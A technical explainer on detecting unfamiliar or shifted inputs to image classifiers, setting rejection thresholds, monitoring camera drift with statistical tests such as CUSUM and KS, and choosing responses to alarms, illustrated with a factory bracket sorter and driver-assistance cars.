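Baek and colleagues tested five detectors on ImageNet-ES, their dataset of photographs of pictures shown on a screen, with EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier. They averaged each detector's score over 1,000 pictures for each of the 54 combinations of camera setting (27 manual settings) and lighting (lamps on or off). Under the model-specific definition, a good detector should accept more pictures at the settings where the classifier is more accurate.

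Two of the detectors were MSP and ViM. The other three modify the network's calculations before scoring:

- ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input picture.
- ReAct cuts off unusually large feature values.
- ASH removes many of the feature values and rescales the rest.

MSP and ODIN, the two oldest methods, tracked accuracy best. ReAct, ASH and ViM tracked it less closely. As accuracy approached zero, ViM's score shifted sharply towards "familiar", so it accepted many images that the network had misclassified.

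Baek and colleagues also computed an F1 score for each combination. This score combines the share of accepted pictures that the network classified correctly with the share of correctly classified pictures that the detector accepted. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ASH and ViM, but ViM did best on five sets of pictures from new classes.

Their explanation is that ViM fails to recognize the unfamiliar features in these photographs. A small calculation suggests one way this could happen. ViM looks for a long residual, but a nearly black picture may produce weak features of every kind. If all the features in the earlier example shrink to a tenth, and the last layer adds no constants of its own, the logits become (0.4, 0.1, 0) and the residual 0.2:

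$$\text{ViM}=2\times 0.2-\ln(e^{0.4}+e^{0.1}+1)=0.4-1.28=-0.88$$

The black picture's ViM score is lower than the clear picture's −0.07, so ViM rates the black picture as more familiar. MSP correctly falls, from 0.94 to 0.41. ViM's error grows with the number of classes. If the features vanish completely, every logit is zero and ViM scores −ln *C* for *C* classes, or −5.3 for 200 classes, whereas a typical training picture scores around zero. Nobody has shown that this happened in Baek and colleagues' experiment, but it would produce the pattern they found.

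For the conveyor, the failure on almost black or white pictures matters less than the weak link between ViM's score and accuracy over the rest of the range, because the brightness histogram would reject those pictures before the network ran. The weak link was found with one network and one camera, so it needed checking on others.

### Does the result hold for other networks?

Other experiments gave mostly similar results. Averly and Chao compared MSP, energy, ViM and two other detectors on several networks. MSP was best at detecting errors on ordinary pictures for every network and generally best on shifted pictures, but no detector was consistently best on new classes. Errors on shifted pictures were easier to detect when the network was more accurate on those pictures. Robustness training can therefore improve error detection as well as accuracy.

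In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) reached the same conclusion about errors for both CNNs and vision transformers. For new classes, the best detector depended on the type of network and on how much the new objects differed from the training data. They could predict a useful shortlist of detectors from how a network's training features cluster, without using any unfamiliar images, though they tested this only on datasets of small images.

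The most thorough recent test is that of Shin and Kim, who compared 20 detectors on 77 kinds of shifted pictures. These included all of ImageNet-C, the renditions, and a set of natural photographs chosen because networks get them wrong. The AUROC here measures how well each detector separates the network's wrong answers from its right ones:

| Detector | EfficientNet-B4 | ConvNeXt-B (a newer CNN) | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
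|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Energy | 0.675 | 0.760 | 0.774 |
| ASH | 0.578 | 0.759 | 0.657 |
| ViM | 0.754 | 0.776 | 0.707 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.423 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.684 | 0.525 | 0.494 |
| CANARY | 0.841 | 0.858 | 0.855 |

Among these detectors, the Mahalanobis distance ranked behind only MSP and CANARY on two networks but did worse than chance on the third. Someone who chose it based on CNN results and then deployed a transformer would have a detector that tended to score wrong predictions as more trustworthy than correct ones.

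Shin and Kim based their own method, CANARY, on their explanation of why the distances do badly. Training arranges the features so that the classes are well separated, and the last layer already uses that separation to compute its answer. A distance over all the features mostly measures this separation again. MSP lacks information about the remaining directions, so CANARY discards the main ones and measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image in the rest. It searches only among correctly classified images of the class the network predicted.

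The method then converts MSP and the distance to percentiles, *s_m* and *s_r*, so that each shows how typical the picture is among correctly classified ones. It combines them as

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

and chooses the weight *w* on clean validation pictures. The weight came out between 0.70 and 0.95, so MSP still supplies most of the score. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift by Shin and Kim's main measure. The extra memory was about 0.6 gigabytes for ImageNet, and the extra time was about 50 microseconds per picture on a desktop graphics card.

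These gains are reliable but small, at most about 0.9 points of AUROC in the table. Simpler combinations can lower AUROC. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) added a plain distance from the class average to MSP and entropy, and the AUROC for finding errors on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.924 to 0.881. That experiment used one network, trained once, and a cruder distance than CANARY's.

Shin and Kim point out that CANARY also can't detect a shifted picture that looks typical of the wrong class. This matters on the conveyor, where dust can hide a bracket's crack and make the bracket look intact.

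#### The winner depends on the definition

ASH detects errors poorly in both camera and simulated tests, but it can rank first when the task is defined differently. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests whether detectors can pick out new classes. It counts every shifted image of a known class as one to accept, even if the network misclassifies it, such as a blurry dog labeled as a cat. The methods are much the same as in the other tests, but here an ASH variant called ASH-S did best among those of its kind.

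A detector tuned for new classes can also reject corrupted pictures that the network classifies correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that none of seven detectors could reject most new-class pictures without also rejecting a large share of those corrupted pictures. On the conveyor, a threshold strict enough to catch gloves might reject half the brackets on a dusty day. The developers can check for this by photographing gloves and brackets through the same dusty lens. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) runs a similar test, applying the strongest simulated corruptions to both known and new classes.

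### Whether these scores ask the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better formulas will not fix this. MSP and energy measure whether the network is unsure which class to choose, and feature distances measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data, and training a network only to separate its own classes does not require it to learn that difference.

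In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two animals' features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, logit-based detectors accepted on average more than 60% of pictures from new classes, at a threshold that accepted 95% of those from familiar classes.

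To estimate how much a better formula could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector has no access to the unfamiliar pictures in advance, so the classifier's performance is a rough ceiling for feature-based methods. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on a difficult set stayed below 0.95. Combining features and logits, as ViM does, did not consistently help. Ensembles have a different problem in principle, because networks trained on more and more familiar data converge on the same predictions, even for objects absent from their training data.

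This is a strong argument against relying on the bracket network to detect a glove, because a two-class network may have learned little beyond thin dark lines, and a glove's seam is one. It is a weaker argument against using MSP to find errors on brackets, where uncertainty about which label to choose is close to what matters. Confident errors remain a problem there, and the arithmetic for (0, 4, 1) shows that no formula using only the sizes of the logits can solve it.

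Li and colleagues also tested the alternative of adding a class for everything else. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. This is a severe limitation on an open road. A factory belt is easier because the staff know what usually falls on it. Training the extra class on a few hundred pictures of gloves, rags and bare belt would probably handle the common cases better than any of the scores above.

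### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold to keep 95% of held-out pictures from normal operation and reject the 5% with the most doubtful scores. Averly and Chao recommend keeping 95% of the *correctly classified* pictures instead. Wrong answers tend to have low confidence, so leaving them out of the calculation allows a stricter threshold. With ResNet-50, all five of their detectors then let through fewer new-class pictures.

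Neither convention includes the cost of rejections. At a false positive rate of 5%, the sorter would send about 356 sound brackets an hour to a worker. At the illustrative €1 each, that would cost about €356 an hour, more than three times the €108 an hour that all its errors cost with a clean lens. With a dusty lens, the sorter misses 28.8 cracks an hour at €50 each, so the same threshold would save more than it costs if it caught eight of them.

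It is more informative to look at the errors that remain among the accepted pictures. Coverage is the share of pictures that the system accepts:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all}},\qquad \text{remaining error}=\frac{\text{accepted and wrong}}{\text{accepted}}$$

Gogulapati reports both for a ResNet-18 that made 708 errors on 10,000 clean pictures:

| Coverage | Errors left with MSP | Errors left with distance alone | Errors left with MSP, entropy and distance |
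|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 (7.1%) | 708 (7.1%) | 708 (7.1%) |
| 90% | 283 (3.1%) | 461 (5.1%) | 286 (3.2%) |
| 80% | 98 (1.2%) | 269 (3.4%) | 171 (2.1%) |
| 70% | 43 (0.6%) | 157 (2.2%) | 111 (1.6%) |
| 50% | 8 (0.2%) | 48 (1.0%) | 34 (0.7%) |

The first and last detectors look equally good at 90% coverage, but at 50% the combined score leaves four times as many errors, because adding the distance moved some of the model's high-confidence mistakes into the half of inputs ranked most trustworthy.

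Papers often condense such a table into one number. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses two:

$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(c)\,dc,\qquad \text{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 G(c)\,dc$$

*R(c)*, the remaining error at coverage *c*, is the number of errors among the accepted pictures divided by the number accepted. *G(c)* divides the same errors by the total number of pictures. For MSP at 50% coverage, *R* is 8/5,000 and *G* is 8/10,000. Lower is better for both. A more accurate network gets a lower AURC even if its detector is no better, so Shin and Kim subtract the lowest AURC possible for that network's accuracy.

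These averages include coverage levels that nobody would use. If workers can recheck one bracket in 20, the sorter has to run at 95% coverage, and the rest of the curve is irrelevant. As in the simulated tests, the developers should count missed cracks separately from other errors, here by plotting how many remain per hour at each coverage level.

#### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold can look good on a few hundred pictures by luck. Gogulapati's procedure guards against this:

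1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the labels of the calibration pictures.
2. For each candidate, count how many calibration pictures it accepts and how many of those are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from the two counts.
4. Among the candidates whose bound is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most.

With 1,000 calibration pictures and a target of 5%, the chosen MSP threshold accepted 845 pictures. The model misclassified 15 of these, an error rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 4.0%. On new pictures from the same collection, the threshold accepted 84.8%, and the error rate was 2.1%.

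The bound is so far above the measured rate because Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of detector, threshold and sample size and required all the bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence. Each bound can therefore have only a 0.05/315 chance of being wrong, or about 0.00016. A single threshold chosen in advance could meet a 5% target with 59 accepted pictures and no errors, but one of 315 needs 171 accepted pictures with no errors. This requirement also reduces coverage when samples are small. After calibration on 250 pictures, MSP could accept only 70.8% of pictures, and the distance score could not meet the target at all.

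The guarantee holds only if future pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, so it no longer applies once the lens gets dusty. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured the gap between real detectors and an ideal one that rejects every error first, and found that the gap grew as simulated corruption became stronger. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant to make confidence more realistic, did not close the gap. With two classes, it cannot do so because it leaves the pictures in the same order of confidence. Deep ensembles improved the order, but the conveyor's small computer may not be able to run even two networks.

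For the bracket sorter, the developers should calibrate with pictures from every dust level in the bench trial, then either keep the strictest threshold or use a separate one for each measured level.

### When most frames are good

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if bad frames are rare. Suppose 1% of frames are bad, and a detector flags 95% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. At 30 frames a second, an hour looks like this:

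| | Bad frames | Good frames |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,080 | 106,920 |
| Flagged | 1,026 | 5,346 |

Only 1,026 of the 6,372 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, if *b* is the share of bad frames, *d* the share of them that the detector catches and *a* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+a\,(1-b)}=\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.16$$

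Catching every bad frame would raise the share of correct flags to only 17%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more, and at a rate just under 1%, half the flags would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one bad frame with one good one, regardless of how rare bad frames are.

A flag is more likely to be correct on a dusty day. If half the frames are bad, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct, and it flags 50% of all frames instead of 6%.

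## Detecting change over a stream of inputs

A film of dust that builds up over a month changes each picture by less than the usual difference between one bracket and the next. A check on a single frame cannot distinguish the dust from this variation, but an average over many frames can. If a measurement varies between brackets with standard deviation *σ*, its average over *n* independent brackets has a standard deviation of only *σ*/√*n*.

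Suppose dust lowers a sharpness score by a tenth of its standard deviation, *σ*. In one picture, that drop is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The average over an hour's 7,200 brackets has a standard deviation of only 0.012*σ*, and the same drop is more than eight times that.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a number to compute from each picture.
2. Store its values from a period when the system worked well, called the reference window.
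3. Compare recent values with the reference using a statistical test.
4. Make the test stricter to allow for repeating it.

The number can be one of the network's features, its confidence or another OOD score, an image measure such as the reading of the black patch, or the predicted class. Even the predicted class can reveal a change. In the earlier cost table, dust cut the number of rejected brackets from about 106 an hour to 58. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, here about 10, so the drop in a single hour is nearly five times the normal variation.

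But a better batch of steel, with 22 cracked brackets an hour instead of 72, would cause the same drop. The black patch distinguishes the two cases because dust changes its reading and better steel doesn't. It is therefore worth monitoring at least one number that depends on the product and one that depends only on the camera.

### Comparing two windows

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of values of a single number. For every value *z*, it takes the share of reference values at or below *z*, *F_p(z)*, and the same share for recent values, *F_q(z)*. The result is the largest gap between them:

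$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|$$

If 10% of the reference pictures have a sharpness below 300 and 25% of today's do, *Z* is at least 0.15. With *n* and *m* pictures in the two windows, chance alone pushes *Z* above about 1.36√((*n*+*m*)/(*nm*)) only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.19 for two windows of 100 pictures and 0.06 for two of 1,000, so the test would detect this change with 1,000 pictures per window but could miss it with 100.

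A common precaution when testing *K* numbers is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by *K*, much as Gogulapati did with the error bounds.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of features at once. It uses a similarity *κ* that is 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as their features move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

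The first two terms are the average similarity within each window, and the last is twice the average similarity between windows. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each window and 0.5 between windows, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6. For two windows from the same source, the result is close to zero. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the program pools all the pictures, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large.

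#### "Failing Loudly"

The best-known comparison of these tests is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The researchers altered the test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with noise, rotation, missing classes and other changes, at several strengths and with 10%, 50% or 100% of the images affected. They then checked whether each detector could identify a shift from samples of 10 to 10,000 images, with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%.

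| Share of shifts detected | 10 pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Network trained to tell old pictures from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Simple KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD, and they worked best on the classifier's output probabilities, which an edge device already computes. But the tests missed the weakest noise in 90% of cases even with 10,000 images, and shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. The study is from 2018 and used tiny images, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

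#### Testing every hour

A test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs every hour will raise more than one false alarm a day on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a permitted false alarm rate of 10% and found that repeating it on growing data soon pushed the rate above 10%. One correction gives test number *i* a share 6/(π²*i*²) of the total permitted rate, and these shares never add up to more than 1, however long the tests go on. With a total rate of 5%, the next test after a month of hourly tests could use a false alarm rate of only about 6 in 100 million, so it would miss most small shifts.

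### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) is designed for continuous use. It works on standardised values *x(t)*, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while the system is healthy:

$$S(t)=\max\left(0,\;S(t-1)+x(t)-k\right)$$

The allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero in normal operation, and an alarm sounds when the sum passes a level *h*. In this invented sequence, *k* is 0.5, *h* is 5 and the mean rises by one standard deviation at the fourth value:

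| *t* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

No single value reaches 2, so a limit on individual values would have to be very tight to detect the shift. The sum triggers the alarm at the tenth value.

Tables from SAS, a statistical software company, list average results for these settings on independent data. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 10 samples. False alarms occur every 931 samples, or every 465 if a second sum is added to detect falls as well as rises.

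| Average time between false alarms | Rises only | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 samples a second | 31 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| One sample a minute | 15.5 hours | 7.8 hours |

Neither rate is tolerable on the conveyor, but a higher alarm level fixes this cheaply. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of samples before an alarm:

$$N\approx\frac{e^{-2\theta b}+2\theta b-1}{2\theta^2},\qquad b=h+1.166$$

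Here *θ* is the true mean minus *k*, which is −0.5 in normal operation and +0.5 after a shift of one standard deviation. With *h* at 11.3 and one sample a minute, a sum that detects only increases gives about one false alarm a year and takes 23 minutes to detect the shift instead of 10.

Each sample should be the average over the minute's 120 brackets rather than one frame. The standard deviation of that average is 0.09 times that of a single bracket, so the same settings detect a change of less than a tenth of the single-bracket standard deviation.

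The allowance, *k*, determines which shifts the sum detects fastest. The best *k* is half the shift to be detected, according to Bourazas's lecture notes, *Statistical Process Control* (2026). In the SAS tables, lowering *k* to 0.25 and raising *h* to 10 more than doubles the time between false alarms, to 2,072 samples. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation still takes about 37 samples, while a shift of one full standard deviation takes 14 instead of 10. This trade-off suits dust, which builds up slowly.

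For a steady build-up of *g* standard deviations per sample, an approximation in Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, amounts to

$$t_{\text{alarm}}\approx\frac{k}{g}+\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 11.3, the two terms are 3.5 days and 8 hours if dust shifts the minute average by one standard deviation a week. Chance variation, which the formula ignores, would usually trigger the alarm somewhat sooner.

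#### When neighbouring values are alike

All these figures depend on samples being independent, but neighbouring frames are far from independent. Suppose a healthy bracket gets an unremarkable score of 0.9 in all 15 frames that show it. With *k* at 0.5, each frame adds 0.4 to the sum, for a total of 6, which exceeds the *h* of 5 and sets off the alarm. Any bracket that scores above 0.83 in all 15 frames would also set it off, and about one healthy bracket in five scores that high.

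Using one value per bracket solves that problem, but the values can still be correlated over longer periods because brackets from the same batch resemble each other and sunlight through the door affects every picture for an hour. The safest remedy is to record several weeks of healthy operation, run the sum over the recording, and raise *h* until false alarms are rare enough. Subtracting the normal pattern for the time of day and sensor temperature also helps. Rabanser and colleagues left correlation between successive inputs as an open question.

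### Harmless and harmful change

Even a perfect detector will raise unwanted alarms, because most change does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the standard training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes lean slightly differently. They also detected a change of viewing angle in a set of object photographs, although this change did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes measures of feature drift as only weakly correlated with loss of performance.

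On the conveyor, a new coating on the brackets might shift every feature while leaving the cracks as clear as before. The production schedule explains such a change, and the developers can record a new reference window for the new product after checking it with known cracked brackets. For seasonal changes, they can keep a separate reference for each range of sensor temperature. They should not let the reference update itself, because it would then come to include dusty images as normal. *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises alarms only for extreme ones. This is convenient for seasonal changes but carries the same risk.

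Harm also needs a careful definition. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests monitors on tabular data, defines a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than chance could explain, which is about 4.8 percentage points for 1,280 cases. By that rule, the dusty lens would count as harmless because it lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a point, even though it hides 40% of the cracks.

### Testing the error rate directly

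Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a model's errors directly, so they don't have to decide which input changes matter. Their method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds an upper bound computed before deployment, plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check it after every picture and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

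The method works for any kind of shift but needs correct labels for at least some of the pictures from the field. They may arrive late. For the conveyor, known cracked brackets would provide them. A simplified version of the betting method that Podkopaev and Ramdas found most sensitive could test whether the miss rate has risen above 5%:

- Start with a stake of 1.
- Multiply it by 8 for each known crack that the network misses.
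- Multiply it by 0.632 for each one that it finds.
- Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.632 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. At the dusty lens's miss rate of 40%, the alarm goes off after about seven known brackets on average. A miss, a find and another miss are enough to set it off, since 8 × 0.632 × 8 is about 40.

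A long clean period would shrink the stake to almost nothing, and later misses would take a long time to restore it. Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this by starting a new test at every step. In the bracket example, this means never letting the stake fall below 1, which turns the test into a cumulative sum of logarithms. The guarantee is now that false alarms are at least 20 brackets apart on average. Raising the limit to 1,000 increases that to at least 1,000 brackets, and the dusty lens then takes roughly 14 brackets to detect.

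In tests on corrupted MNIST digits, the method raised alarms consistently only when the digits had been shifted sideways or up and down, a change a person would hardly notice. On CIFAR-10, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful by the study's measure. As intended, the method ignored changes that look serious but leave the results intact.

### Doing without labels

#### A second model that predicts errors

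In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. They track how often the predicted error exceeds a threshold, because this only requires the second model to rank inputs roughly by error. On simulated shifts in tabular data, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected 48%, with 2% false alarms.

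Their guarantee covers only false alarms. It assumes that good predictions that the second model rates as bad do not become more common in use, and harmless dust might break that assumption. Thick dust causes a worse failure, which the guarantee does not cover. If the dust hides a crack in the picture, the second model will probably predict no error.

#### Disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead measures disagreement between versions of the same network. The network's last layer has a range of plausible weights rather than one fixed set. For each batch of pictures, the method draws many versions of that layer and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate exceeds nearly all the rates recorded on healthy batches.

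With a permitted false alarm rate of 10% and batches of 50 images, the method detected the loss of accuracy in 99% of trials on tissue images from another hospital and in 74% on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. On records of heart patients, the rate was 69% but varied widely between training runs. The method also raised no alarm on hospital data that changed over several years without making the predictions worse.

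It depends on harmful shifts making the versions disagree. If the crack is invisible, they will all agree on "sound".

#### Hiding part of a known signal

A radio receiver has an advantage over most cameras because part of each transmission is known in advance. Darabi and colleagues hide a quarter of these known signals from their model, have it reconstruct them, and feed the error into a cumulative sum. This method requires no labels. The printed target beside the conveyor could give a camera a similar known reference.

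The detector's guarantee assumes independent measurement windows and a correct estimate of the noise. In simulation, the detector met its false alarm target in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 with a threshold that allowed more for extreme values. The simulation used a new device in most windows, so the results may not hold for a device that stays connected for a long time.

Choosing between receivers by this measured error could also lose more data than using a conventional receiver. On one test schedule, it lost 33 to 39% of data blocks, while the conventional receiver lost 16 to 17%.

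#### Why some losses leave no trace

Suppose brackets made from a new supplier's steel develop cracks too thin for the camera to resolve. Pictures of these brackets are identical to pictures of sound ones, so the stream of pictures does not change while the number of missed cracks rises. Anything a program computes from the stream, including its alarms, also stays the same.

Accuracy depends on both the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, and the distribution of labels given those inputs, *p(y|x)*, but unlabelled images provide information only about *p(x)*. Two situations with the same *p(x)* and different *p(y|x)* are therefore indistinguishable without labels. If accuracy has fallen in only one of them, a method that always raises an alarm there must also raise a false alarm in the other. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites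 *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) among the works that prove such limits. Each label-free method avoids these limits by assuming something about the kind of change that will occur. Inspecting a few brackets with known cracks each day tests that assumption, but only for the kinds of crack they contain.

### What fits on the device

A cumulative sum stores one number, while a KS test on 1,000 reference values needs about 4 kilobytes of memory. Darabi and colleagues measured 0.13 microseconds per cumulative-sum update on an ordinary processor, compared with 5,180 microseconds for one run of their small network.

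MMD needs more computation and memory. For two windows of 1,000 pictures each, with 512 features per picture, it requires about 2 million comparisons, or a billion multiplications, and 16 megabytes to store the similarities for the random splits. A small computer could do that once an hour. Nguyen and colleagues' method doesn't require storing training data or retraining the network on the device, but the developers have to train the network with the special last layer from the start.

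### Comparing devices across a fleet

One camera's record cannot always separate a faulty lens from a change in the world, but the records of several cameras often can. If average confidence falls by 2 points on every camera in December and by 9 on one of them, the extra 7 points probably come from that camera. The pattern of alarms narrows down the cause:

| Cameras that raise an alarm | Likely cause |
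|---|---|
| One | Its lens, mount or sensor |
| All in one hall | Dust, lighting or weather |
| All with the same firmware | An update |
| All that inspect one product | A change in the material |

*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) automates this search across mobile devices. Each device compares its model's confidence with a threshold and sends the result to a central log, along with details such as the device's identity, location and software version. The researchers also considered running KS tests on the device, but these did slightly better than the simple threshold with batches of more than four pictures and worse with smaller ones, so they kept the threshold.

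Individual flags are unreliable, so the system looks for details that flagged entries share. It ranks each detail by its risk ratio, which is the share of entries with the detail that are flagged divided by the share of entries without it that are flagged. If 8 of 10 cameras with new firmware raise an alarm and 3 of 30 others do, the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The system then changes every entry with the top-ranked detail to "not flagged", recalculates the ratios and checks whether the next detail still stands out. This keeps it from attributing alarms to a hall merely because most of the hall's cameras have the new firmware.

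The search can find only causes that appear in the log. Hao and colleagues give the example of a faulty batch of lenses whose maker nobody recorded. The system might then wrongly attribute the change to the phone model or the location. For the conveyor cameras, the log should include the lens's production batch, the date of the last cleaning and the product on the belt. These entries take a few bytes each, so the pictures can stay on site. By default, Hao and colleagues' system also uploads 1% of the pictures for retraining, which some sites may not allow.

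Comparing cameras across a fleet also cannot detect a fault that they all share. If 20 cameras in equally dusty halls lose contrast at the same rate, none stands out from the others, and the change can be detected only by comparing each camera with its reference from installation day.

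## Acting on an alarm in time

An alarm about a bad picture is only useful if somebody can act on it before the picture leads to harm. On the conveyor, the final deadline is when a cracked bracket leaves the hall, which may be hours away. When a car drives into fog, there may be two or three seconds to respond.

### Six responses and what they need

| Response | What it needs | When it fails or is unsafe |
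|---|---|---|
| Retake the picture | A fault that passes quickly | Dust, fog or a frozen picture spoils the next frame too |
| Clean the lens | A nozzle or wiper, and dirt that comes off | The machine cannot manage without the camera meanwhile |
| Slow down | A task that is easier at low speed | Traffic behind cannot see the car slowing |
| Use another sensor | A sensor that the same cause does not affect | Both are affected, or the second cannot do the task |
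| Ask a person | Somebody alert, with time and a true view | The deadline is shorter than the person's reaction |
| Stop | A safe place to stand still | The machine is in a traffic lane or in the air |

Retaking the picture is the least disruptive response to an alarm. Each bracket appears in about 15 frames, so the sorter can discard a frame that interference has damaged. A car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) moves one metre between frames, so it also has time for a few retakes.

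Cleaning works only on dirt the machine can reach. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to the carmaker Tesla, distinguishes conditions that a car can clear from those it cannot. Wipers may deal with rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and changing the exposure may deal with light shining into the camera. Wipers cannot clear fog or dust in the air. The camera may also have no view during cleaning. If cleaning takes two seconds, four brackets pass uninspected in that time, or a car at 30 m/s travels 60 metres.

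Slowing down gives the system more time and shortens the braking distance. It does little for the bracket sorter, because slowing the belt doesn't make a crack obscured by haze any easier to see.

A person who takes over from a vision system needs an accurate view of the scene. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query into Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view picture can freeze while the driver is reversing. Ford had recalled the vehicles for this in 2024, but five owners complained of frozen pictures after the repair. A frozen picture of an empty driveway is more dangerous than a black screen because the driver has no reason to doubt it. For the same reason, a worker rechecking a doubtful bracket should examine the bracket itself instead of a picture of it.

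Stopping is often the default response to an alarm, but on a road it can be the most dangerous one. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas stood still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. In one of them, the car had stopped on a freeway in Mesa before another vehicle hit it from behind (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so outsiders can't tell whether they were responses to a sensor problem, but a stationary car is in the same danger either way.

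### When a second sensor helps

Two sensors are much safer than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two cameras is blind 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year. If the causes are unrelated, both are blind together for 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. Now suppose that a share *β* of each camera's blind time comes from causes that affect both. With *p* as the share of time that each is blind,

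$$P(\text{both blind})\approx\beta p+\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

With *β* at 10%, the result is 0.108%, or about 9.5 hours a year. A small shared cause makes the pair ten times worse, and a third camera of the same kind would hardly help.

A second camera beside the first protects against a loose cable or a splash of mud on one lens, but fog blinds both, and so does low sun if they face the same way. Lidar measures distance with laser light, so it works in the dark, but fog scatters that light too. Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog and fine dust barely weaken them. Sun glare doesn't affect them. Radar still has weaknesses, such as wet snow on its cover, and it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. A car with only radar left may detect something ahead but still be unable to finish the journey.

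The system also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and report an obstacle in 1% of the moments when the road is empty, and that these errors are independent:

| Rule | Missed in clear air | False braking in clear air | Missed when the camera is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 2% | 1% |
| Brake only if both do | 2% | 0.01% | 100% |

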